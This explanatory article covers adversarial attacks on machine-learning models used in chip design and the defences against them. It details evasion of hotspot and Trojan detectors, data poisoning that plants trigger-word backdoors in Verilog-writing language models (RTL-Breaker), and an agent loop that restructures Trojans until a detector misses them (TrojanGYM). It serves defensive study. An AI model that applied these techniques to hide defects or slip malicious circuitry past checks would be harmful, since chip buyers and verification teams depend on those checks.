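# Defending machine-learning models in chip design against adversarial manipulation

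## Learned models in chip design and how they are attacked

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software engineers use to design chips and check them before manufacture. Most of it works from logic or physics. For example, a simulator computes what a circuit does, and a rule checker measures the shapes that will form it. Over the past decade, researchers and vendors have added machine-learning models that estimate such results from earlier examples with much less computation, and since about 2023 they have added language models that write hardware code. An attacker who controls part of a design or part of a model's training data can search for inputs that the model gets wrong, and so get a defective pattern or a malicious circuit past a check. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The Dark Side*, a study of security in machine learning for EDA, that most practitioners were not fully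 aware of the problem.

### From hardware code to mask

A chip begins as a specification in ordinary language. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that follow. Engineers write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or VHDL. This code specifies which values move between the circuit's storage elements and what logic acts on them along the way. Engineers seldom write all of it, because buying finished blocks from other companies saves time. Logic synthesis then translates the code into a netlist, which describes the circuit as gates and the wires (nets) that join them. Placement and routing give each gate a position and each wire a path, producing the layout, a drawing of the physical shapes on every layer of the chip. The manufacturer uses the layout to make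 masks, the plates that pattern the light in photolithography, and uses the masks to print the layers onto silicon wafers.

Shapes on an advanced chip are often smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so the image blurs, and how one shape prints depends on what lies around it. The printed shapes therefore differ slightly from the layout. Mask engineers compensate by adjusting the shapes and by adding sub-resolution assist features (SRAFs), small bars that help neighbouring shapes print but are too thin to print themselves. Design rule checking (DRC), an automatic test of sizes and spacings, catches the obvious errors. Some patterns pass every check but are still likely to print wrongly, with a line broken or two lines fused. These patterns are called hotspots, and enough of them will ruin a large share of the chips on a wafer.

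Learned models are now used at every one of these stages. At RTL, language models turn English descriptions into Verilog. VeriReason, a system that Ghimire and colleagues describe, reached 83.1% functional correctness on VerilogEval, a standard set of test problems. Such scores need some caution. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) cites an investigation that found VerilogEval contamination rates near 100% in most commercial models, meaning that the test problems had leaked into the training data.

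A netlist, particularly one that includes third-party blocks, may contain a hardware Trojan, which is malicious circuitry that typically lies idle until a rare condition occurs and then causes harm, such as leaking a key or halting the chip. Many learned Trojan detectors are graph neural networks because a netlist is a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges. These networks compute a description of each gate by combining its features with those of its neighbours, repeat the step to include information from more distant gates, and then classify the gate or the whole circuit.

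During placement, models predict congestion, which occurs where there are too many wires for the available space. Xie and colleagues write the task as a function f: ℝ^(d×h×c) → {0,1}^(d×h). They divide the layout area into a grid of d by h cells and describe each cell with c numbers, and the model outputs a 1 for every cell where it predicts congestion. Their experiments use 7,131 placements of 74 designs. Once the layout is finished, a hotspot detector classifies small square images of it, called layout clips, as hotspot or non-hotspot. The detector is usually a convolutional neural network, a type of model long standard for photographs.

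### Why engineers use a model where an exact tool exists

Most of these tasks also have a slower but more reliable method. Running the router shows the actual congestion. Engineers can simulate generated code and use an equivalence proof to compare it with a trusted reference. Lithography simulation shows how a pattern will print. Trojan detection is the exception, because no tool can determine whether a block contains unrequested circuitry without a trusted copy of the circuit.

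Lithography is the clearest example of trading some accuracy for speed. As Semiconductor Engineering's *Fast LFD flows with pattern matching and machine learning* explains, a chip manufacturer supplies designers with qualified models of its process, and designers run simulations on them to find hotspots. These simulations are accurate but slow. To save time, designers can match the layout against a library of troublesome patterns and simulate only the matches. According to SemiWiki, large patterns match too little and miss hotspots, while small ones send many harmless places to the simulator. A learned detector also selects which places to simulate, but it can generalise somewhat beyond the library. Dempsey (2020), in *Litho hotspot analysis gets machine-learning turbocharge*, reported that Samsung Foundry and Mentor, a Siemens business, had used one on two test chips. It cut the area that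 needed full simulation to between 1% and 5% and found 90% of the potential problems. Siemens now advertises hotspot detection up to 100 times faster with machine learning.

When a hotspot detector is used as a filter, the simulator checks only the clips that the detector flags, so it cannot catch a hotspot that the detector misses. A defence must also be fast, because speed is the only reason to use the detector. If the detector is a hundred times faster than the simulator, a defence that runs it a hundred times on each clip would cancel the gain.

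Two rates measure this trade-off. If a hotspot (or a Trojan) counts as a positive, the true positive rate is the share of real hotspots that the detector flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless clips that it lets through. A detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate but is useless because it filters nothing out. Suppose a layout yields a million clips, of which 1,000 are hotspots. At a true negative rate of 98%, the detector sends 19,980 harmless clips to simulation. If a defence lowers that rate to 90%, the number rises to 99,900, so a seemingly modest fall of eight points means simulating five times as many harmless clips.

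### Learned models in commercial tools

Prediction and optimisation models have been on the market for years. According to Chuang in *Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained*, Synopsys, one of the three large EDA vendors along with Cadence and Siemens, deployed DSO.ai, a tool that searches over design settings, in 2018. Xie and colleagues noted that by 2022 commercial tools let users build their own models of delay and congestion. EEJournal (2021) published an announcement that a Cadence hotspot analysis tool with models from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries had qualified for two of that company's production processes. Siemens' product page for *Calibre LFD* describes a supervised regression model that locates and predicts potential hotspots in layouts.

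Models that write hardware code are at an earlier stage of adoption. In September 2025, Synopsys (2025) reported that its top customers were using its assistants to search documentation and write scripts, but only early-access customers were using them to generate RTL. During 2026, vendors turned to agents, which use a language model to operate design tools over many steps. In July, Synopsys (2026) showed an agent that runs chip verification from test plan to debugging. Customers were evaluating it, and the company planned to release it in the second half of the year. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, found that all three vendors were moving from assistance with single tasks to long autonomous runs. In September, Cadence introduced an agent that writes RTL from a specification, which Honda was evaluating for automotive chips. Cadence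 said it would offer the agent to selected customers in the fourth quarter, according to its press release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *Cadence Expands ChipStack AI Super Agent*.

In late 2026, learned hotspot and congestion prediction is established commercial practice, and customers are trialling learned RTL generation. The new agents have not replaced the exact tools; they "all answer to older tools" (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). The Trojan detectors in the attack literature come mostly from research groups.

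### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Suppose a supplier has hidden a Trojan in a block, and the buyer runs a graph neural network over the netlist. The Trojan activates on a rare combination of signals, which it detects with a cluster of AND gates, and the network has learned to associate such clusters with Trojans. The supplier replaces some of the AND gates with NAND gates followed by inverters. The logic is identical, so the Trojan still works, but the changed graph may lower the detector's score below the threshold. This is a legal change, meaning that it keeps the circuit's function or passes the design rules and so looks like ordinary design work. On a layout, the attacker might instead add a permissible SRAF beside a hotspot.

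Knechtel and colleagues used this kind of rewriting in NetDeTox, a program that substitutes selected gates to evade graph neural networks trained to detect pirated designs. It succeeded in 90% of test cases. The altered circuit often took up less area than the original, so defenders cannot rely on added area to reveal an attack.

The usual measure of evasion is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model misjudges. Normally only inputs the model judged correctly before the attack are counted, because models also make errors without being attacked. Xie and colleagues point out that a model trained on a small processor in an old manufacturing process cannot be expected to do well on a large one in a new process, and such errors should not count as the attacker's success. If a detector finds 360 of 400 hotspot clips before an attack and only 90 of those 360 afterwards,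 the attack success rate is 270 out of 360, or 75%. A study that divides by all 400 clips would report 67.5% for the same attack. The true positive rate falls from 90% to 22.5%, if the 40 clips missed at first stay missed. Comparing two defences therefore requires knowing which denominator each study used.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data to change what the model learns. Language models for RTL are vulnerable because their developers often collect Verilog from public repositories. In RTL-Breaker, an attack that Knechtel and colleagues summarise, the planted examples pair a rare word such as "secure" or "robust" with bad hardware. The trained model behaves normally until a prompt contains the word. Asked for an adder, it might supply a ripple-carry adder, which passes each carry from one digit to the next, instead of the faster carry-lookahead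 design. Both add correctly, so functional tests alone would not reveal the problem. Checking labels can also miss poisoning, because every planted example in a clean-label attack is correctly labelled.

A backdoor is a hidden model behaviour that a particular trigger, here the rare word, sets off. It is easy to confuse with a hardware Trojan, partly because both have triggers. A backdoor is in a model's weights and responds to something in the model's input during chip design, whereas a Trojan is in the circuit and responds to a condition on the chip's own signals while it runs. Either can exist without the other. The slow adder comes from a backdoor but contains no Trojan, and a dishonest engineer can insert a Trojan by hand without using a model. They can also occur together, since the same attack can make a model write Trojans into the code it generates. Removing the Trojan from that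 code would repair that design, but the model could still write Trojans into others.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, an attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can calculate how its output responds to any change in the input. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but such attacks still work well enough in practice. TrojanGYM, another system in the review by Knechtel and colleagues, has an agent write a Trojan, checks that the design works, and restructures the code based on a detector's score. By repeating this cycle, it reached an evasion rate of 83%.

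The access an attacker can realistically get depends on how the model reaches its users. Xie and colleagues describe several arrangements. A vendor may offer a trained model as a black box, probably through a cloud service. A model may be white-box because its developers published it or someone broke into a local copy. A vendor may also sell only the method, built into an EDA tool, and have customers train the model on their own designs. Or a design company may keep everything in-house, which Xie and colleagues consider much less vulnerable to malicious attack. That seems right for evasion by outsiders, but less so for poisoning if the company trains on design blocks it bought.

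The products of 2026 fit this scheme fairly well. GPT-Synopsys, a chip-design model that OpenAI and Synopsys are developing together, will run on OpenAI's infrastructure. According to the joint release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, the model is not trained on customer data. That closes one route for data poisoning, but not the others. By contrast, customers can run Cadence's Maestro models on their own machines and train them further on their own designs, as Downing (2026) reported in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*. Those customers are then responsible for the integrity of the data they add.

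The basic white-box attack is the gradient-sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the input (for a hotspot detector, the pixel values of a clip) and y is its correct label. The loss L measures how far the model's output f(x) is from that label. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel's value increases. The sign function reduces each rate to +1, −1 or 0, and ε sets how far each pixel moves. The attack adjusts the input to raise the loss while holding the weights fixed, whereas training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights and lower the loss. Stronger versions of the attack take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

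Very small changes to individual pixels can change a model's prediction because their effects add up. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels whose weights average 0.01 in absolute value. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. With the usual logistic conversion of scores to probabilities, that drop can turn a hotspot probability of 82% into 18%.

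A small gradient-based change to pixel values would go unnoticed in a photograph, but it makes a layout invalid. Each point on a mask either belongs to a shape or does not, so a pixel with the value 0.03 cannot be manufactured. Such changes suit netlists even less, because a circuit cannot contain three hundredths of a gate. The gradient can still show an attacker where a model is sensitive, but the change itself must be one that a designer could legally have made.

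## Deciding what an attacker can change

The legal changes an attacker can make depend on who the attacker is. A company that sells a finished circuit block can redraw the block's layout but cannot alter the buyer's training data, whereas an employee who draws layouts may influence both. Before choosing a defence, a defender writes down a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can alter and what they can see. A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, since no model withstands an attacker who can rewrite its weights.

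The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause wrong predictions (for example, to hide a hotspot or a Trojan), to make the model unusable for others, or to extract private information. Capabilities include control over the training data, the model's weights or source code, and the inputs it receives in use, as well as the ability to submit queries. Another capability is choosing the labels of training examples, which a clean-label attacker cannot do. Evasion requires control of the inputs and some way of learning how the model responds to them. A backdoor planted through poisoned data requires more, because the attacker must first get examples into the training set and later put the trigger into a design. Knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, with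 grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

### Sellers, insiders and suppliers

Research on hardware Trojans has long used threat models of this kind. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) names three parties who could insert a Trojan: the seller of a circuit block, the company that designs the chip, and the foundry that manufactures it. Treating each as trusted or untrusted gives seven combinations with at least one untrusted party. A defender of learned design tools can exclude the foundry, because it would alter the chip after the design-stage checks have finished, and a better design-stage detector would not help.

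In the best-known example, the attacker is the seller of a circuit block. *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company considering a hard macro, a block sold as a finished layout. The buyer runs a learned hotspot detector over the layout as a quick quality check. The seller has cut corners and wants to pass the block off as sound, or wants to waste the buyer's time and money. The seller can change any shape in the block, within the design rules and the circuit's promised function, but cannot change the detector. According to Shakya and colleagues, most purchased blocks arrive as hard macros or in encrypted form. This also limits the defender, because a buyer without a readable netlist cannot use a Trojan detector that works on netlists.

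Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Busters*, consider a malicious designer inside the company instead. This insider can plant a backdoor by drawing layouts that go into the hotspot detector's training set, but does not control the training process or choose the network. To escape notice, the insider uses a trigger shape that already occurs in the company's layouts and keeps it clear of existing shapes. The insider also makes sure that adding the trigger does not turn a harmless clip into a hotspot, which would make the clip's label false. The other designers do not know who is malicious or what the trigger looks like.

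A third kind of attacker supplies the data or the trained model itself. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) explains why a design company might accept a code-writing model from a stranger. Confidentiality, cost and delay can rule out cloud-hosted models for proprietary designs, and clean pairs of specifications and RTL code are too scarce for most companies to train their own. They may instead adopt a compact model that someone else has fine-tuned, even though they cannot verify its whole training history. The supplier controls the model's weights as well as its training data. Someone who publishes bad Verilog in a public repository controls much less and cannot be sure that anyone will train on it. *RTLGuard* assumes that the defender has the suspect model and a small set of trusted examples, but cannot see the poisoned data or the trigger.

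### What each deployment reveals

What these attackers can see depends on how the model reaches its user. The table shows what each of the four arrangements that Xie and colleagues distinguish means for a block seller who wants to evade the model and for someone who wants to poison it.

| Arrangement | What a block seller can learn | Who could poison the training data |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor runs a trained model as a cloud service | Its outputs, by submitting queries | The vendor's staff and data suppliers |
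| The trained model is public, or someone has stolen it | Its structure and weights | Anyone who contributed to the original training |
| A vendor sells the training method inside an EDA tool, and customers train the model | How a copy trained on other designs behaves | The customer's designers and block suppliers |
| The design company builds and keeps its own model | Very little without an insider | The company's designers and block suppliers |

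A cloud service hides less than the first row suggests, because an attacker can train a substitute on the model's outputs. Xie and colleagues trained a congestion model and then simulated an attacker who could only query it. They had the model label a separate collection of layouts and trained a substitute on those labels. They measured both models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen congested location above an uncongested one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The original reached 0.806, and the substitute, trained without any true labels, reached 0.796. Adding a small amount of correctly labelled data to its training raised the substitute to 0.811. An attacker can compute gradients on such a substitute just as on a stolen model, use them to craft adversarial designs, and then try those designs on the original.

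### From small noise to legal changes

Image research usually lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. For a limit ε, the permitted inputs are

{x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i}.

This limit also keeps the correct label fixed. A photograph of a horse with faint noise added still shows a horse, so any new label from the model must be an error.

On a layout, almost nothing in that set is a shape anyone could manufacture, because the pixels are binary. NIST cites two studies of network security that ran into the same difficulty: attacks designed for continuous data produced examples that could not exist in practice. The rules that Liu and colleagues give in *Bias Busters* are a better starting point. An attacker may turn pixels from 0 to 1, which adds metal, but may not turn them from 1 to 0, which would remove it. The new pixels must keep a minimum distance from existing shapes,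 and they must change together in blocks that form a regular shape. In a netlist, the main requirement is that the circuit still computes the same function, as it does after the gate replacements that Knechtel and colleagues used. The defender can therefore replace the noise limit with a set of legal changes:

{x′ : x′ passes the design rules, does what x does, and differs from x only where the attacker has access}.

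This set excludes faint noise but allows changes that are very large by the standards of image research. At one pixel per nanometre, a bar of 40 by 90 nm switches 3,600 pixels from 0 to 1. Adding a legal shape to a layout can also change how the neighbouring shapes print, and so change the correct label. Someone therefore has to check whether the altered clip still contains a defect.

For congestion prediction, Holtz and Cheng (2024), in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, define the allowed changes in a way that avoids this last problem. A global router, which plans the rough course of each wire, divides the layout into tiles and uses only which tile each gate is in. Holtz and Cheng let the attacker move a small share of the gates, each within its own tile, so the global routing stays the same and a good predictor's output should hardly change. The predictor's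 input does change, because it depends on the gates' exact positions.

Holtz and Cheng used the model's gradients to choose which gates to move. Moving 1% of them cut the average squared congestion predicted by a convolutional network from 0.010 to 0.0012, so a crowded design looked almost free of congestion. Moving a random 1% as far as the tiles allowed did not lower the prediction, which was 0.012. This definition of what an attacker can change is slightly too generous because it allows gates to overlap, and some of these placements might fail a later check. It is still much closer to real design work than pixel noise is.

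### Noise on a routability model

Xie and colleagues ran the conventional noise attack on a routability model, which predicts congestion from a placement. They used projected gradient descent, a multi-step version of the gradient-sign method that pulls the input back inside the noise limit after each step. They altered an input map that shows the clock tree, the wiring that distributes the chip's timing signal, and the storage elements it serves. The predicted congestion was close to the truth before the attack and almost meaningless afterwards.

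The noise was visible, unlike in most noise attacks on photographs. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to the map being nearly binary and partly to the model having only two classes per location, which leaves fewer boundaries for an attack to cross.

Access is a bigger obstacle than visibility. The design software computes the map from the placement inside the design company's own flow, so a block seller cannot edit it. Xie and colleagues accept that outsiders would have difficulty reaching such an input, and they consider lithography models more exposed because layouts often come from third parties. An insider who could alter the map could probably alter the prediction too, which would be simpler. The altered map also may not correspond to any placement of real gates. The experiment proves that the network is sensitive to its input, but it is weak evidence that anyone could exploit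 this. Holtz and Cheng move the gates themselves, so their changes correspond to positions on a chip, but they too assume an attacker with access to the placement and the model's weights.

### Hiding hotspots with assist features

Neither objection applies to the block seller's attack on a hotspot detector, because the seller controls the layout and every change is a shape that could belong there. The fullest account is the 2020 journal version by Liu, Yang and colleagues, *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD*.

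Liu and colleagues generated 10,403 clips, each 2 by 2 micrometres, containing vias (small vertical connections between wiring layers) and sub-resolution assist features (SRAFs). They could not use public clips from a 2012 contest because those lacked the design rules and lithography settings needed to check an attack. They used simulation to label the clips, counting a clip as a hotspot if any measured edge of a via printed more than 2 nm from its intended place. They then trained two convolutional networks on 8,000 of the clips, network A with 9 layers and network B with 15.

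The attack adds SRAFs to a hotspot clip until the detector classifies it as harmless. Each addition must satisfy four constraints:

- It goes on the SRAF layer only, which leaves the vias and therefore the circuit's function alone.
- It is a rectangle 40 nm wide and between 40 and 90 nm long.
- It lies at least 40 nm from every other SRAF.
- It stays out of the forbidden zone, which extends 100 nm from the edges of each via.

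The networks take a compressed version of the layout image as input. A preliminary step divides the image into blocks, applies a discrete cosine transform to each (which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns) and keeps only the coarsest 32 or 36 components. An attacker who altered those components directly could not turn them back into a layout, because the finer ones are missing and the rebuilt pixels would not be exactly 0 or 1. But each component is just a weighted sum of pixels, so Liu and colleagues added the transform to the front of the network as an extra layer, which let them compute gradients with respect to the layout itself.

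Let P be the probability the detector gives to "hotspot". The attacker wants the output to be 1 for "non-hotspot" and 0 for "hotspot", and the squared distance from that ideal is

L = ((1 − P) − 1)² + P² = 2P².

The white-box search first computes the gradient of L at every pixel. It then considers a bar B of each of six lengths at every permitted position on a 40 nm grid, and adds up the gradients of the pixels that the bar would cover:

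s(B) = Σ ∂L/∂xᵢ, over all pixels i in B.

A strongly negative sum suggests that adding the bar would lower the loss, but a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a new bar takes each pixel it covers from 0 to 1. The search therefore shortlists the 180 most promising bars, about 11% of the candidates, and runs the detector on each. It inserts the bar that lowers L the most and repeats the process on the altered clip. It stops when P falls to 0.5 or below, or after 20 bars.

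Without gradients, the black-box search cannot shortlist bars, so it runs the detector on every permitted bar, inserts the best one and repeats. It needs the probability P, because the label "hotspot" alone would not show which bar came closest to changing it. If 180 bars are 11% of the candidates, a full search takes about 1,600 queries for each bar inserted, or about 6,700 for an average clip against network A. A vendor who charges for queries or counts them might well notice. Other methods need fewer queries, and according to NIST, recent black-box attacks usually need under 1,000.

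Liu and colleagues tried the white-box search on 500 hotspot clips and the black-box search on 150. They used only clips that the detector had already flagged correctly.

| | White-box, network A | White-box, network B | Black-box, network A | Black-box, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked clips that the detector no longer flags | 99.7% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Share of those that simulation confirms as hotspots | 84.4% | 77.4% | 86.7% | 77.9% |
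| Corrected success rate | about 84% | about 66% | about 86% | about 73% |
| SRAFs inserted per clip (mean) | 5.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Share of the clip's area changed (mean) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Average time per clip | 8.6 s | 45.1 s | 350.5 s | 677.3 s |

The black-box attacker did at least as well as the white-box attacker, despite knowing less, because its search tests every candidate and always finds the best next bar, which the gradient shortlist sometimes omits. Using gradients made the attack about 40 times faster on network A and 15 times faster on network B. Around 13% of the successful white-box attacks on network A added only one bar, and half added four or fewer.

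These trials used only some of the legal changes. Liu and colleagues placed bars only horizontally, at 40 nm steps, and away from the clip's border, so an attacker who searched more widely would have had more options. However, the trials used design rules from older processes, with features of roughly 32 to 45 nm. Newer processes have more complicated rules, which leave less room for additions and may make a successful addition harder to find.

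The scenario is also somewhat unusual because it assumes that the seller delivers a layout that already contains SRAFs, which mask engineers commonly add later. If the manufacturer removed the seller's SRAFs and generated its own, the planted bars would never affect printing. By then, however, they would already have served their purpose of getting the buyer to accept the block.

### How many hidden hotspots are real

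SRAFs are meant to make layouts print better, so an attacker who adds them at random places may accidentally repair the defect. The detector's new "non-hotspot" classification is then correct. Liu and colleagues therefore simulated the altered clips with the same settings they had used to label the originals.

The corrected success rate counts only clips that the detector no longer flags and that still print badly:

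- white-box, network A: 0.997 × 0.844 = 0.841, or about 84%
- white-box, network B: 0.855 × 0.774 = 0.662, or about 66%

For network B, this means that the detector stopped flagging about 428 of 500 attacked clips. About 331 of these were still hotspots, but the attack had repaired the other 97, which the uncorrected rate counts as harm. The error also varies between detectors, so it can distort comparisons. The gap between the two networks is 14 percentage points before correction and 18 after it.

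The names of these measures can mislead anyone comparing studies. The 2019 preprint calls the uncorrected figure the "attack success rate". The journal version renames it the "perturbation success rate" and uses "true attack success rate" for the corrected figure. The journal version's results for detectors retrained on attacked layouts are also uncorrected.

Even without an attack, network A missed 29% of hotspots and network B missed 28%, and each flagged 28% of harmless clips. The attack figures exclude these missed hotspots because Liu and colleagues attacked only clips that the detector had caught. Suppose a seller's block contains 1,000 hotspots and the buyer uses network A, which misses 290 of them without any attack. If the seller attacks the other 710 at the measured white-box rates, about 597 are still defects but go undetected, and about 110 are no longer defects. The detector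 then misses 887 real defects, almost a third of which it would have missed anyway. The seller still benefits from the attack, because without it the buyer would have received 710 correct warnings about the block.

Detectors this weak would also make poor filters, because they would send more than a quarter of all harmless clips to simulation. More accurate detectors can evidently be evaded too. Liu and colleagues ran a limited test on the 2012 contest clips, using a network similar to A that caught 92.7% of hotspots and passed 98.5% of harmless clips. They added small printable shapes in place of SRAFs, under spacing rules that they had to infer, and the black-box search succeeded on 127 of 164 clips, or 77.4%. The additions covered 2.1% of the area, several times more than in the main experiment. Without the lithography settings, nobody could check how many of these clips were still hotspots,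 so the success rate is not corrected for any that had become harmless.

When Xie and colleagues repeated the SRAF attack on their own hotspot detector, it succeeded on only 17.1% of the clips, rather than 99.7%. They give no reason for the difference. Their detector was trained on a larger set of 34,356 clips, which may have helped it resist the attack, but they did not test this. The success rate probably depends heavily on the detector and the layouts, so a company would have to measure it on its own detector and layouts.

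Attackers who cannot query the buyer's detector must prepare the layout against a different one, and whether this works is similarly uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested the clips that had succeeded against network A on network B, which still flagged every one. A third network, with 13 layers, missed 10.5% of them. All three had nearly the same accuracy, so they had apparently learned to rely on different features of the layouts. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, expect attacks prepared on a substitute model to work on the original. The two views are compatible because Liu and colleagues trained each network independently, whereas an attacker with query access can train a substitute to imitate the target's answers, including its errors. Neither group tried the SRAF attack with such a substitute, so a defender has no good evidence yet that keeping the weights secret is enough.

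## Protecting training layouts against poisoning

An insider who draws some of the layouts a hotspot detector trains on can plant a backdoor, so that the detector later passes any hotspot containing a particular small piece of metal. Keeping the detector's weights secret does not prevent this. Attackers can also poison models that write hardware code, but with layouts the defender has an advantage. A lithography simulator can label any new clip, and the best-documented defence depends on this.

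### How the insider plants a trigger

Liu, Tan and colleagues first demonstrated the attack in *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (2020). Their longer study, *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (2020), describes the insider's procedure. The insider picks one of the smallest shapes already in use, such as a cross or a square, tries it at many positions on 100 sample clips, and chooses the position at which the most clips pass DRC. The required distance from existing metal is 65 nm. The insider then adds the shape at that position to every non-hotspot clip, simulates the results, and discards any clip that breaks a rule or has become a hotspot.

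The remaining clips are legal and harmless, and they all contain the same shape in the same place. A network lowers its training loss by using any feature that separates the two classes, and this shape separates them very well because it was not added to any hotspot in the training set. The network therefore learns to treat the shape, known as the trigger, as evidence of a non-hotspot, alongside the real features of layouts that print well. When the insider later adds the trigger to a real hotspot, it outweighs the evidence of a defect, and the network classifies the clip as a non-hotspot.

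In the first demonstration, Liu and colleagues added 7,586 poisoned clips to a clean training set of 72,363 non-hotspots and 104,855 hotspots, an increase of about 4.3%. The trained network classified 97% of the test hotspots containing the trigger as non-hotspots. Its accuracy on ordinary clips was unchanged, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

The longer study varied the amount of poison. Poison equal to 0.05% of the clean data had almost no effect. Predictions began to shift at 0.1% for one trigger shape and 0.3% for another, and at 3% the attack succeeded nearly every time. Liu and colleagues also planted both triggers in one network, and each then worked on up to 99% of hotspots. Changing the type of network gave little protection. Residual and sparse networks also learned the backdoor, as did a binarized network, whose weights can take only two values.

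### Why simulating the clips again finds nothing

A company would not detect this attack by simulating every training clip again and comparing the results with the labels, because the insider has already run the same simulation and kept only the clips with true labels. Such an audit would expose an insider who had labelled hotspots as harmless, but here each poisoned clip is correct on its own. The model is misled by a correlation across thousands of clips, which DRC and simulation miss because they check one clip at a time.

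Searching for unusual clips is also difficult. Liu and colleagues plotted the training inputs with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto a plane so that similar items lie close together, and the poisoned clips did not stand out from the clean ones. This is fairly weak evidence, since a flat map can hide a difference that a statistical test would find. When they applied t-SNE to the backdoored network's last hidden layer, clips with the trigger formed separate groups. A defender might be able to use that separation, but in the team's later study of a smaller dataset, harmless clips with and without the trigger lay together in that layer.

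### General backdoor defences

Researchers in image recognition have developed many ways to remove a backdoor from a trained network. In *Bias Busters*, Liu and colleagues considered three of them but ran only Neural Cleanse, ruling out the other two by argument.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. It searches for the smallest change that, applied to many different inputs, pushes the network towards one class t:

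minimise over m and Δ:  Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

The mask m marks the pixels to overwrite, Δ holds their new values, and the sum runs over the inputs x. The last term penalises large masks, with strength λ. If the search recovers the trigger, the defender can retrain the network to ignore it. When Liu and colleagues ran the search on a backdoored detector, it produced a shape that looked almost nothing like the real trigger. They attributed this to the search being free to change any pixel, whereas a real trigger must follow the layout rules. Adding those rules to the search might help, but they left that for later work. They also judged the shape by its appearance and did not report retraining the network on it, which might still have weakened the backdoor.

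In its original form, Neural Cleanse also needs more classes than a hotspot detector has. It reconstructs a trigger for every class and flags the class whose trigger is abnormally small, but two classes are too few to establish what size is normal. Xie and colleagues point out more generally that many attacks and defences designed for classifiers with many classes do not carry over to EDA, where most predictive models choose between two classes or estimate a number.

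Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network that a backdoor is thought to occupy. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, deletes the neurons that stay inactive, and trains the rest a little more on clean data. Data that are certainly clean are hard to get in the insider scenario, because every clip comes from the company's own designers and nobody knows which of them is malicious. If the sample contains the trigger, the neurons that respond to it will be active and survive, and the further training will reinforce the backdoor. Fine-pruning therefore does not apply under this threat model, although Liu and colleagues did not show that it fails. It might still be useful to a company that could have a few thousand clips drawn under supervision.

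NNoculation also needs clean data. It first retrains the network on clean inputs with random noise added, which partly suppresses the backdoor. It then trains a second network to turn clean inputs into ones that look poisoned, which reveals the trigger. Random noise on a layout produces shapes that break the design rules, and it may also turn a harmless clip into a hotspot or the reverse. The second problem seems more serious, because a detector can learn from a picture of an illegal layout, but training on clips whose correct labels are unknown may do harm.

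### Making hotspots that contain the trigger

The defence in *Bias Busters* alters the training data instead of the trained network. Ordinary data augmentation makes extra examples by changing existing ones in ways that preserve the label, such as rotating a picture of a cat. Liu and colleagues instead use small edits intended to change the label, which they call cross-class augmentation. If these edits turn some poisoned non-hotspots into hotspots, the training set will contain hotspots with the trigger, and the trigger will no longer be a reliable sign of a harmless clip. The defender does not need to know the trigger's shape or which clips contain it, but must therefore process every clip.

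The procedure has five steps:

1. In each clip, select the metal shapes that touch the central region, a square 195 nm wide in a clip 1,110 nm wide, and a few others at random.
2. Choose a fixed number of edges on each selected shape and move each edge inwards or outwards by a random distance, typically a few nanometres. Repeat this to make the required number of variants.
3. Run DRC and discard the variants that fail.
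4. Simulate the rest to find out whether each is a hotspot.
5. Keep every variant of an original hotspot. From original non-hotspots, keep only the variants that have become hotspots, because the others would swamp the training set with harmless clips.

The experiment used 19,050 clean non-hotspots, 950 clean hotspots and 2,194 poisoned non-hotspots. The poisoned samples equal about 11% of the clean data, far more than the 3% that was enough in the attack study. Liu and colleagues trained one network with 9 layers and another with 13. They measured attack success by how often the detector classified test hotspots containing the trigger as non-hotspots. This measure includes hotspots that a detector would have missed without a backdoor.

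| Variants made per clip | Attack success, 9 layers | Attack success, 13 layers | Computing time on one thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 84% | none |
| 3 | 68% | 38% | 0.7 days |
| 6 | 46% | 23% | 1.4 days |
| 12 | 38% | 18% | 2.8 days |
| 25 | 23% | 5% | 5.7 days |
| 50 | 8% | 4% | 11.5 days |
| 100 | 11% | 4% | 23 days |
| 200 | 2% | 6% | 46 days |
| 500 | 3% | 1% | 115 days |

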